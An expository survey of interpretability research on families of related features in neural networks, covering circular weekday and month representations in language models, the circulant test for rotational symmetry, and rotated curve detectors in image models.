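# Families of related features in language models: circles, Fourier features and parallel copies

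## What it means for features to be transformed copies of one another

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To do this, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers change step by step. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers represent. Researchers usually treat each list as a sum of features, each of which stands for a property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog.

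Researchers have mostly catalogued features one at a time, but some features seem to belong to sets whose members are transformed copies of one another. The standard example is the seven weekdays, because moving each day forward by one gives the same seven days. Researchers have proposed similar structure for numbers, for positions in a text, and for one concept as it appears in several languages. Deciding whether a model contains such a set requires some definitions and a little linear algebra.

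### Activations, features and dictionaries

An activation is the vector of numbers a model holds at one layer for one token. Language models keep one running vector per token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) write an activation as x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where each vᵢ is the direction of one feature, with length one, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature. We can read a feature back by taking the inner product of x with vᵢ, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For two vectors of length one, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

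A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and models appear to represent far more properties than that. The proposed explanation is that models store more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example in which three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only one feature is active, the reading along its own direction is correct and the readings along the other two are negative, so setting negative readings to zero recovers everything exactly. If all three are equally active, they sum to zero, which is the same result as an empty input. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active at once.

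Researchers do not know the directions in advance, so they commonly estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on how many dictionary entries are active. Each entry is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature of the model. Shi and colleagues give a reason for caution, reporting that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

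A feature can also span several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function from some of the inputs to a space of one or more dimensions. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A feature that combined latitude and longitude would be reducible, since the two might vary independently. "Breed of dog" would also be reducible if each breed has its own direction. Their main example of an irreducible feature is the circle of weekdays that they found in two language models.

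Circular features are compatible with the idea that representations are linear. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separates two claims that earlier work had treated as one: that features are one-dimensional, and that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He considers the second claim more fundamental, and a circle can satisfy it. He also suggests continuity as a sign that several directions form one multi-dimensional feature. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the days of the week form one continuous feature rather than seven directions that happen to be near each other.

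Researchers use two kinds of experiment to see how changing an activation affects the output. In activation patching, they replace part of an activation with its value from another prompt and check whether the output changes accordingly. In steering, they shift an activation in a chosen direction or along a chosen path.

### From shifting a weekday to a map on activations

The transformations can be defined on the concepts alone, without reference to the model. For the days of the week, "move forward by k days" gives seven transformations, one for each k from 0 to 6. Doing two of these shifts in a row gives another of the seven (three days and then five days is eight days, which is the same as one), each shift has an inverse, and moving by zero days changes nothing. These properties make the seven shifts a group. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and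 Miolane, 2026) sets out the vocabulary using the twelve months. A group acts on a set of concepts when each transformation sends concepts to concepts in a consistent way. For both months and days of the week, some shift leads from any member to any other, and only the shift by zero leaves a member where it was. Once any day is chosen as day zero, each day therefore corresponds to exactly one shift.

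Let f(x) be the vector with which the model represents concept x. The representation is equivariant if transforming the concept changes the vector by a matching, fixed transformation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) writes this as f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in the group, where g acts on the concept on the left side and on the representation on the right. Because the transformation is fixed, the map that takes the vector for Monday to the vector for Tuesday must also take the vector for Saturday to the vector for Sunday.

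A feature family is a set of features in which one fixed kind of transformation turns each member into another. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, uses the term in much this sense for an image model, and calls two features symmetrical when some transformation in the group turns one's dictionary vector into the other's. Olah and colleagues describe less regular families, including some with "holes", where a transformed copy is missing, and others whose transformations have a weaker structure than a group.

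The definition is also too easy to satisfy. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* that whenever f gives different concepts different vectors, a matching action on the vectors exists, because we can define it by lookup. For days of the week, we find which day a vector stands for, advance the day, and return the new day's vector. Any seven distinct vectors therefore qualify. The definition has content only if we restrict what kind of map the action can be.

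### Permutation, rotation, offset

In the permutation form, each member of the family is a separate feature, and the transformation moves activity from one to the next. Olah and colleagues describe ten neurons in an image model that detect curves at ten orientations. The neurons' outputs form a list of ten numbers, and turning the image by a tenth of a circle moves each number, at least approximately, to the next place in the list. A weekday family of this kind would have seven features, one per day.

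In the rotation form, the members lie in a shared subspace, usually a plane, and the transformation rotates that subspace. Higgins and colleagues represent any cycle of N steps by placing step x on a circle at an angle of 360x/N degrees. Moving one step forward then means multiplying by a two-by-two rotation matrix, which is the same from every starting point. Two dimensions are enough for any N, whereas the permutation form needs N features.

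A constant offset adds the same vector v every time. Older word-embedding research found word pairs that differ by roughly the same vector, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat this as one of several distinct things people mean by a linear representation. A nonzero offset cannot represent a cycle such as the days of the week. Adding v to Monday seven times has to lead back to Monday, so 7v = 0 and v must be zero. Higgins and colleagues ran into the same limit when they trained a network on pictures of an object in a small grid world where stepping off one edge brings the object back at the opposite edge. The network learned coordinates in which each move was a translation, so it lost the wrap-around.

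These forms can overlap. If seven weekday features have perpendicular directions of equal length, the map that permutes them also preserves all lengths and angles, so it is a kind of rotation in seven dimensions. This arrangement differs from a circle, which needs only two dimensions and places neighbouring days closer together than distant ones. A transformation can also combine a matrix with an offset. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss relations of the form tᵢ ≈ Atⱼ + b, where the same matrix A and vector b apply to every pair in the relation.

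Wattenberg and Viégas also describe how a single matrix could copy an entire dictionary. Suppose a layer takes information about the previous token, y, multiplies it by a matrix A to keep it separate from information about the current token, x, and adds the two. The activation becomes x + Ay, and an SAE would probably find each concept twice, once as v and once as Av. They call these duplicates echo features. When they wrote, it was an open question whether real networks contain many of them, but the example is useful because the transformation marks which token a concept came from and has nothing to do with the concept's meaning.

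### Clusters and hierarchies

Features can be related without forming a family. The features in a cluster only need to have similar directions, so swapping the labels on two dog breeds leaves the cluster as good as before. On a circle of weekdays, a single rotation moves each day to the next, and this would no longer be true if the labels on Tuesday and Friday were swapped. The members of a family also don't need to be similar. If the weekdays are evenly spaced around the circle, Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions.

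A hierarchy relates general features to more specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (2024) defines one feature as the parent of another if the parent must fire every time the child does. The term "feature families" can be confusing here, because O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) use it for hierarchies in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on numerical summaries of over 420,000 scientific abstracts and grouped the latents into sets, each with one frequently active parent for a broad concept and several rarer children. Such a hierarchy doesn't include a transformation that turns one child into the next, but the two structures can coexist. For example, "is a weekday" is a parent of "Tuesday", and a shift by one day maps each of the seven children to the next while leaving the parent unchanged.

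### Why a linear map proves little

Requiring the lookup map to be linear (multiplication by a matrix) restricts it very little when it covers only a handful of concepts in a large model.

For any seven linearly independent vectors v₀, …, v₆, there is a linear map that sends v₀ to v₁, v₁ to v₂, and so on, with v₆ going back to v₀. The map can act in any linear way on the remaining dimensions. Linearly independent means that none of the vectors is a weighted sum of the others, and seven unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions will almost always qualify. Such a map exists whatever the vectors represent, and for each of the 720 ways of arranging them around a cycle. So finding a matrix that carries each weekday vector to the next is not evidence of any structure specific to weekdays.

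Yao and colleagues cite a more general result. When the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are sampled inputs, and the sampled vectors are linearly independent, no similarity measure that is unchanged by any invertible linear map can distinguish two representations. They order the classes of maps by how much each preserves. Affine maps (any invertible matrix plus an offset) keep straight lines straight but can change every angle and length. Similarities preserve angles. Isometries preserve angles and lengths, so they move a set of points rigidly. The narrower the class of maps allowed, the stronger the claim that features form a family, and there is a simple test for rigid maps.

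### The circulant test

A linear map is orthogonal if it preserves every inner product, and therefore every length and angle. Rotations and reflections are the familiar cases. The inner products ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ of the seven weekday vectors, numbered v₀ to v₆ in order, form a seven-by-seven table called the Gram matrix. This matrix is circulant if each entry depends only on the separation j − i, counted around the week so that v₀ follows v₆. The vectors for Monday and Tuesday then have the same inner product as those for Thursday and Friday, and as those for Sunday and Monday.

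An orthogonal map Q with Qvᵢ = vᵢ₊₁ for every day exists exactly when the Gram matrix is circulant. To prove one direction, if Q exists, then ⟨vᵢ₊₁, vⱼ₊₁⟩ = ⟨Qvᵢ, Qvⱼ⟩ = ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, so moving both days forward by one leaves the entry unchanged. Repeating this step shows that each entry depends only on the separation between the two days, so the matrix is circulant.

For the converse, suppose the matrix is circulant, and define Q on weighted sums of the vectors by sending the sum of cᵢvᵢ to the sum of cᵢvᵢ₊₁. The squared length of the new sum is the total of cᵢcⱼ⟨vᵢ₊₁, vⱼ₊₁⟩ over all pairs. Because the matrix is circulant, this equals the total of cᵢcⱼ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, which is the squared length of the old sum, so Q preserves lengths. Q is also well defined, because two ways of writing the same vector differ by a sum of length zero, and Q sends that to another sum of length zero. Since Q preserves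 all lengths, it also preserves all inner products, and it extends to the whole space by fixing every vector perpendicular to all the vᵢ.

Eldar and Bölcskei's *Geometrically Uniform Frames* treats the general case, with any finite commutative group in place of the seven shifts. It also shows that a set of vectors has this kind of symmetry exactly when a Fourier transform over the group diagonalises its Gram matrix. For seven real vectors, this means that a cyclic family splits into a constant part shared by all the days and at most three planes, in which a shift of one day is a rotation by 51.4, 102.9 or 154.3 degrees. The family is a plain circle when its vectors have components only in the 51.4-degree plane and possibly the shared part.

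If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one centred on the origin, neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, and the inner product of any two days' vectors is the cosine of the angle between them.

| Days apart around the week | Angle between the vectors | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 1 or 6 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 2 or 5 | 102.9° | −0.22 |
| 3 or 4 | 154.3° | −0.90 |

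Each row of the Gram matrix contains the same seven numbers (1.00, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62), shifted one place to the right from the row above, which makes the matrix circulant. A symmetric seven-by-seven matrix has 28 independent entries, but only four if it is also circulant. The map Q is the two-by-two rotation matrix with rows (0.62, −0.78) and (0.78, 0.62), and applying it seven times makes a full turn.

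Activations from a real model will never satisfy this exactly, but we can measure how closely they come. Storan and colleagues do this for tables of how often words occur together. They average each set of entries that the symmetry would make equal, then calculate how much of the variation in the table the averages explain. The same method works on a Gram matrix. Researchers usually subtract the mean of the seven vectors first, which removes whatever all weekdays have in common. A true family keeps its symmetry after this subtraction, because a map that cycles the members leaves their mean unchanged.

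Features can also pass the test because their directions are unrelated. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and in 4,096 dimensions two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.016 in size. Seven random vectors of equal length therefore have a Gram matrix close to the identity, which is circulant in every order. Evidence for a circle therefore requires off-diagonal entries that are far from constant and vary with separation. The 21 pairs of weekdays fall into three groups of seven, for separations of one, two and three days, and a convincing circle shows large differences between the groups and small ones within them. Shuffling the day names gives a baseline. A few shuffles will fit as well as the calendar order, because a map that advances the week by one day advances it by two when applied twice, so the order that takes every second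 day (Monday, Wednesday, Friday and so on) is also circulant. Among these orders, the calendar order is the one in which neighbours are closest.

Another worry is whether angles inside a model mean anything. If the circle of weekdays is squashed into an ellipse, the Gram matrix stops being circulant, although a single linear map still carries each day to the next. That map is informative here because seven vectors in a plane are far from independent. Yao and colleagues argue that the choice of inner product is part of the claim, and that the architecture sometimes rules a choice out. Attention layers compare "query" and "key" vectors to determine which tokens to draw information from. In ordinary dot-product attention, one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by a compensating one without changing the model's output, so the angle between two keys depends on an arbitrary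 choice of how to write the weights. This freedom does not apply to the residual stream, where most of the work on weekdays takes place. Even there, Yao and colleagues would want the geometry to recur across training runs before anyone attributes it to more than the one model studied.

### Geometry, prediction and use

Three questions apply to every proposed family:

- Is the geometry there?
- Does one transformation predict members it was not fitted on?
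- Does the model use it?

The circulant test is one way to check the geometry of cycles, but offsets and parallel copies need their own tests. A circle in a plot is weaker evidence than it seems, because a researcher who searches many projections of the data has many chances to find one.

Testing a proposed transformation on held-out data guards against linear maps that fit only because they are flexible. If the vectors for the seven days are linearly independent, an unrestricted matrix fitted to six of the day-to-day steps can send the seventh anywhere, so the fit doesn't predict that step. A rotation in a known plane is more constrained, because one step fixes the angle and the other six can then test it. The plane must be estimated from data that exclude the held-out day, or the fit will already contain information about the result it is supposed to predict.

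Whether a model uses the geometry is a separate question from both. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can extract it" up to "an account built on it predicts behaviour it was not fitted to", and they stress that one level does not imply the next. The geometry could come from the training text alone, because text has its own symmetries. For example, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. A model might learn a circle from such statistics without ever using it in a computation.

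The direction that best predicts a behaviour can also differ from the direction that best steers it. Wattenberg and Viégas point to several reports of this and suggest echo features as one possible cause, since a probe may detect a copy that later layers mostly don't use. For a weekday circle, the direct experiment is to rotate a Tuesday activation by 51.4 degrees within the plane, leave everything outside the plane unchanged, and check whether the model answers as if the day were Wednesday.

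## Rotated copies of one detector in image models

Researchers first described feature families in networks that classify photographs. Transformations are easy to test in these networks, because researchers can rotate a picture, run the network again and compare the activations. Most of the early work used InceptionV1, a 2014 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network: it applies the same detectors at every position in the image, so shifting the picture sideways shifts the activations sideways. Its designers built in this symmetry but no similar one for rotation, size or colour.

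Olah and colleagues nonetheless found that many of its neurons are rotated, mirrored, resized or recoloured versions of one another. Small circle detectors in early layers have larger counterparts in later ones. Different neurons detect different hues surrounded by their opposites, and dog-snout detectors form left-facing and right-facing pairs. Rotated copies are most common in the early layers and mirrored pairs in the middle ones, plausibly because edges occur at every angle in photographs while dogs rarely appear upside down.

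Two transformations can also interact. Some neurons respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so they vary in both hue and orientation. Shifting both hues halfway round the colour wheel swaps the two sides, which gives the same detector as rotating the original by 180 degrees.

Other cases are looser. Olah and colleagues include detectors for long-snouted and short-snouted dogs, although no simple operation on a photograph shortens a snout.

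### The ten curve detectors

The best-studied family is the ten curve-detecting neurons in mixed3b, a fairly early layer. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) took photographs that strongly activate one of these neurons and rotated them step by step. As the curve turns away from the neuron's preferred orientation, its activity falls off in a bell shape while another neuron's activity rises. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call this pattern joint tuning and treat it as evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing.

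Photographs contain much besides curves, so Cammarata and colleagues also tested the neurons on artificial curves of varying orientation and radius. Some of these curves raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference, but tiny changes in orientation or radius sometimes changed the response sharply, so the neurons respond less smoothly than their tuning curves suggest.

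### How the weights rotate

Each neuron adds up the activities of neurons in the previous layer, multiplied by weights, and outputs zero if the total is negative. Let W(a → b) be the weight from neuron a to neuron b, and let T(a) be the neuron that corresponds to a after a rotation. A neuron here includes its position in the image, so T changes both the position and the orientation of a detector. Olah and colleagues found that the weights approximately follow the rule

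W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

This means the weight between two neurons stays the same if we rotate both together. The same rule holds for shifts in convolutional networks because their designers force the weights to be equal. InceptionV1 came close to satisfying the rule for rotations through training alone.

The rule explains how a family in one layer produces a family in the next. Let h(a, x) be the activity of neuron a on image x, and let Rx be the rotated image. If the earlier layer is equivariant, then h(T(a), Rx) = h(a, x). On the rotated image, neuron T(b) receives the sum over all a of W(T(a) → T(b)) · h(T(a), Rx). Each weight equals W(a → b) by the rule, and each activity equals h(a, x) by equivariance, so the sum equals the input to b on the original image. If b and T(b) have the same threshold, the later layer is equivariant too.

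A network can also build rotated copies from earlier features that mostly ignore orientation. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, studied fifteen neurons in the layer before mixed3b that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other. This pattern often occurs where a sharp object is in front of a blurred background. All fifteen detectors get their strongest weights from the same two clusters of earlier neurons. Schubert and colleagues summarised each cluster using matrix factorisation, then tested the summaries on artificial patterns. One responded to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, mostly regardless of orientation.

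A detector for "fine on the left, coarse on the right" has positive weights from the fine-texture cluster on the left and negative ones on the right, with the signs reversed for the coarse-texture cluster. The other detectors have the same layout rotated to other angles. The same two factors also appear in networks without InceptionV1's bottleneck between these two layers. This matters because passing signals through a small number of channels could produce two tidy clusters by itself.

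The opposite kind of circuit merges rotated copies into a neuron that responds the same way at any rotation. In one example from Olah and colleagues, the input neurons respond to green on one side and purple on the other, at various orientations, and the output neuron responds to a green centre surrounded by purple. At each point around the centre, the output neuron needs positive weights from the detector whose green side faces inwards. Rotating the picture moves the activity from one such detector to another with an equal weight, so the total input doesn't change. The weights form the same pattern as in the texture circuit, with inputs and outputs swapped.

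When both layers contain rotated copies, the weights depend on the angle between the two detectors. Olah and colleagues show this for four early and four later curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart. Each later detector has positive weights from the early detector at its own orientation and negative weights from the one at the opposite orientation. If we ignore the spatial layout, the four-by-four table of weights is roughly circulant, like the table of inner products for days of the week evenly spaced on a circle. Olah and colleagues chose these eight neurons because their weights were unusually clean, so we can't infer from them how closely a typical pair follows the rule.

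These weights also give some evidence that the network uses its families. Of the twenty neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to the texture detectors, eight help detect boundaries. Many of them respond the same way whichever side has the fine texture, as one would expect of a neuron that detects the edges of objects.

### A network with forced copies, and missing members

People who look through hundreds of neurons for patterns may find ones that aren't there. As a check, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies and the other half had to be unaffected by rotation. They made no effort to tune it, and its accuracy was "abysmal", but its mixed3b layer still contained counterparts of several large families in InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp curves that stick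 out and fur parting in a given direction.

They count this as a successful prediction, since the design didn't require those particular detectors. I would treat the choice of detectors as the main evidence, because the design guaranteed the rotated copies.

The families in the original network are less regular. Olah and colleagues note that one member may have slightly different connections from the rest, and even the curve detector family is missing some members. Cammarata and colleagues found two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations that the ten neurons cover. The gaps are there partly because other neurons, called double curve detectors, respond to curves at two very different orientations and help fill them.

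In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found some of the curve detectors that were missing among single neurons. Some latents matched known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations that had no dedicated neuron. The network therefore represented those orientations through combinations of neurons, as superposition would predict.

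One double curve detector split mainly into three latents, one for each of its two orientations and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty on active latents, the third became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the third was an artefact of the SAE. Gorton did not survey every family, but these examples show that an apparent hole in a family can come from the choice of units to examine.

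### Group crosscoders

Olah and colleagues found these families of features by laboriously inspecting neurons. Gorton's group crosscoder automates part of the search when the transformation is known. A crosscoder is an SAE variant in which each latent helps reconstruct several sets of activations, such as those from different layers. In Gorton's version, the sets come from 32 versions of the same image, made up of sixteen rotations, each with and without a mirror flip.

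Gorton trained the crosscoder on mixed3b, using ten positions from each ImageNet picture and following each position to where it lands after the transformation. The crosscoder receives only the activations for the original picture and has to predict those for all 32 versions. Each latent's dictionary vector therefore has 32 blocks, each describing the network's activations on one version of a picture when the feature appears in the original.

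This makes rotated copies easy to recognise. If two latents detect the same curve, but one is turned by 22.5 degrees relative to the other, both go through the same sequence of activations as the picture rotates, with one a step ahead. Shifting the blocks of one vector by one place should therefore make it match the other. Gorton measured the similarity of two latents by trying all 32 such rearrangements and keeping the highest cosine.

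On a two-dimensional map based on this measure, the latents formed clusters that largely matched the families people had proposed by hand. The clusters were less distinct on a map of latents from an ordinary SAE. However, that map used plain cosine similarity, which treats two orientations of one detector as different directions, so some of the improvement may come from the similarity measure rather than the crosscoder's dictionary.

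Comparing the blocks within a single latent also reveals that latent's symmetry. The blocks of a curve latent matched only after a full turn, while those of a line latent matched again after half a turn, because a line rotated by 180 degrees looks the same. The comparison showed this difference without any prior information about which latents were lines.

### One matrix for a quarter turn

Another approach is to look for a single map that describes how the whole activation changes when the image is rotated. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, pointed out that such a map always exists if the image can be recovered from its representation, because one can recover the image, rotate it and compute the representation again. The interesting question is whether a simple map works for every image.

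They tried this on a hand-designed image description that records the directions of edges. They fitted the maps on 1,000 images and tested them on another 1,000. An unrestricted linear map overfitted badly because it needed about a million parameters even for a small patch. The maps worked much better when each output could depend on only a few inputs, which makes a map more like a permutation.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the idea to the activations of small neural networks. Their synthetic images contain four shapes, one in each quarter, chosen from eight kinds. They trained two autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and studied the 256 numbers in the middle layer. If ψ(x) is this activation for image x and g is a rotation by 90 degrees, they looked for one matrix M such that

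ψ(gᵖx) ≈ Mᵖψ(x) for p = 1, 2, 3, 4.

The same matrix must predict the activations after a quarter turn when applied once, after a half turn when applied twice, and so on. The fitted matrix explained 98.7% of the variance in the rotated activations on average. A baseline that assumes rotation changes nothing explained 5% for the convolutional autoencoder and 49% for the autoencoder with fully connected layers.

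This is stronger evidence than a matrix that carries seven weekday vectors around a cycle, because M and its powers have to work for many different images. But the setting is favourable, because an autoencoder has to keep each shape's orientation to reconstruct the image, and these two were trained on pictures in all four orientations.

Erdogan and Lucic then used M to build an equivariant SAE. An ordinary SAE may need a separate latent for each orientation of a shape. Theirs learns to give all four rotations of an image the same latents, uses them to reconstruct the activation for a reference orientation, and multiplies the result by M the required number of times. They compared their SAE, which had 2,048 latents, with ordinary SAEs of 2,048 and 8,192 latents.

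The comparison used 180 yes-or-no questions about the images, such as whether a given shape appears in a given position or orientation. Simple classifiers answered these questions better from activations rebuilt by the equivariant SAE than from those rebuilt by either ordinary SAE. The equivariant SAE generally did worse on the usual trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparse latents. Its rebuilding step also requires the applied rotation as an input, which the ordinary SAEs don't receive, and this may explain some of its advantage on questions about orientation.

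In an expanded version of the work, Erdogan and Lucic also fitted matrices to three networks that other researchers had trained. The table gives the share of variance explained for 90-degree rotations.

| Images | Network | Assuming no change | Fitted matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | General-purpose vision transformer | 0.950 | 0.981 |
| Galaxies | ZooBot, trained on galaxy images | 0.908 | 0.942 |
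| Blood cells | DinoBloom, trained on blood-cell images | 0.777 | 0.883 |

The activations of these larger networks change much less when the image rotates, so high scores in the last column are less impressive than they look. Compared with assuming no change, a single matrix removes about 62% of the error for the shapes, 37% for the galaxies and 48% for the blood cells, so it captures a real part of the effect but far from all of it.

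### Why sentences are harder

Gorton's method and the equivariant SAE both need a transformation that researchers can apply to any input. They can rotate a million photographs with a few lines of code and no theory about what the network represents, but rotation doesn't apply to sentences.

The nearest equivalents in text to rotating an image are substitution and translation into another language. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" works in "the meeting is on Tuesday", but in "Shrove Tuesday" it produces a day that doesn't exist. Translation can change the number and order of the words, so a token may have no match to follow in the other version, as Gorton followed a point in a rotating picture. Researchers who study language models therefore have to guess which change relates the features before they can test it, much as Olah and colleagues did with long and short snouts. They can easily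 miss a family based on a change nobody has thought of.

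## Days and months arranged in circles

One way around this problem is to search a model's features first and then ask what they represent. Engels and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The clearest structures they found were circles of weekdays and months. They also showed that moving a point around such a circle changes how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answer calendar questions. Researchers disagree about whether the weekday circle is a continuous ring or seven points in order.

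### Measuring whether a feature splits

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so finding a plane in a model's activations doesn't show that the model has a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for irreducible features, which are neither separable nor mixtures under any rotation or shift of the coordinates. Suppose we rotate and shift a feature's coordinates, then divide them into two groups, a and b. The feature is separable if a and b are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). It is a mixture if the inputs fall into two non-overlapping sets and b is zero throughout one of them.

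Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

Mutual information measures how much we learn about one variable from knowing another, and it is zero when the two are independent. Engels and colleagues rotate the points in the plane by 1,000 different angles, sort them into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and calculate the mutual information from the counts. A circle has high mutual information at every angle, because knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for its vertical one.

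The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around some line:

M(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²] ).

Here v is a direction in the plane and c is an offset. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side of the line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. Feucht's *Notes on Geometry Papers* gives the example of a supposedly two-dimensional feature that lies along one axis for 60% of tokens and along the other axis for the remaining 40%. A band around the first axis contains 60% of the points, so the index is about 0.6 and the feature is probably a mixture.

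An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Feucht notes that most groups of GPT-2 latents have a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4, which suggests that they split into simpler parts.

Both indices measure how activations are distributed, not how the model uses them. Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on interventions, which would test whether a subspace can be divided without changing the model's answers. They rejected it because it requires a specific set of prompts, which would have ruled out an open-ended search.

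### Searching the dictionary

The search relies on how an SAE represents a circle. Two latents are enough to span the plane, but both would have to be active for almost every point, and training penalises active latents. With a larger dictionary, the SAE can reduce this penalty by spreading many latents around the circle so that only a few are active at a time.

Engels and colleagues checked this on artificial data. An SAE with two latents used both for every point on a circle, while one with ten latents spread them around the circle and used only some for each point. Latents that are close together on the circle have similar directions, so grouping latents by cosine similarity should recover the plane of the circle. In a second test, with data from two circles in perpendicular planes, this grouping recovered the planes almost exactly.

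They sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations using only the latents in that cluster, leaving out any activation for which none of those latents was active. They viewed the results in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They calculated both indices in up to four planes per cluster and averaged each index across those planes.

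The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 by S × (1 − M). Engels and colleagues had already picked out these three by looking through plots of about 500 clusters, so the ranking is more a check on the indices than a separate discovery. Another reasonable way of combining the two indices ranks the clusters 8th, 105th and 12th, so the case for months is less robust than the case for weekdays or years.

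The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the cluster is active, which also sets the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the full shape is closer to a cone. Years, unlike days and months, don't repeat. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement of years as U-shaped.

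Mistral's SAE had 65,536 latents, too many for the same clustering method, so Engels and colleagues linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours and dropped any link with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This gave roughly 2,700 clusters at layer 8, and they inspected about 2,000 of them. They found the weekdays and months again, but no other features that were both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

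They looked at about 2,500 clusters across two models and found five interpretable curves. They say they don't know why there were so few. They may have failed to recognise some features, most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or such features may be rare. The method only groups latents that point in similar directions, so it would also miss a family whose members are nearly perpendicular.

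### Replacing one day with another

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven days and seven intervals give 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and twelve intervals give 144 month prompts. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest score among the possible answers.

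| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

In 13 of its 18 wrong answers about weekdays and 17 of its 19 about months, Mistral gave the day or month immediately before the correct one. GPT-2 did about as well as random guessing, although it has both circles. A model can therefore have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic. We would expect this if the circles come from word statistics, as Karkada and colleagues argue.

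The main experiment is a form of activation patching at the token that names the day or month. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations at that token to their top five principal components, then fitted a linear map, which they call a circular probe. It sends the reduced activations for day α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7) on a circle of radius one. For months, the 7 becomes 12.

To replace Monday with Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything else to its average over all the prompts. If x̄ is the average activation, W projects onto the five components and P is the probe, the new activation is

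x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(Thursday) − PWx̄),

where P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which maps a point on the circle back to the five components. The formula uses only Thursday's position on an ideal circle, never an activation from a prompt that mentions Thursday. If the answer changes to match, the position must carry enough information to identify the day.

They measured success by comparing logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before it converts those scores to probabilities. They subtracted the logit of the new correct answer from that of the old one, so a more negative difference means a more successful replacement. In the early layers of both models, changing the position on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, and usually better than replacing all five components. The effect disappeared around layers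 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token of the prompt.

This is good evidence that the model can identify the day from the circle alone. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally identifies the day, because averaging the rest of the activation removes any other copies of the day that the model might use. The experiment also does not show how the model adds the interval.

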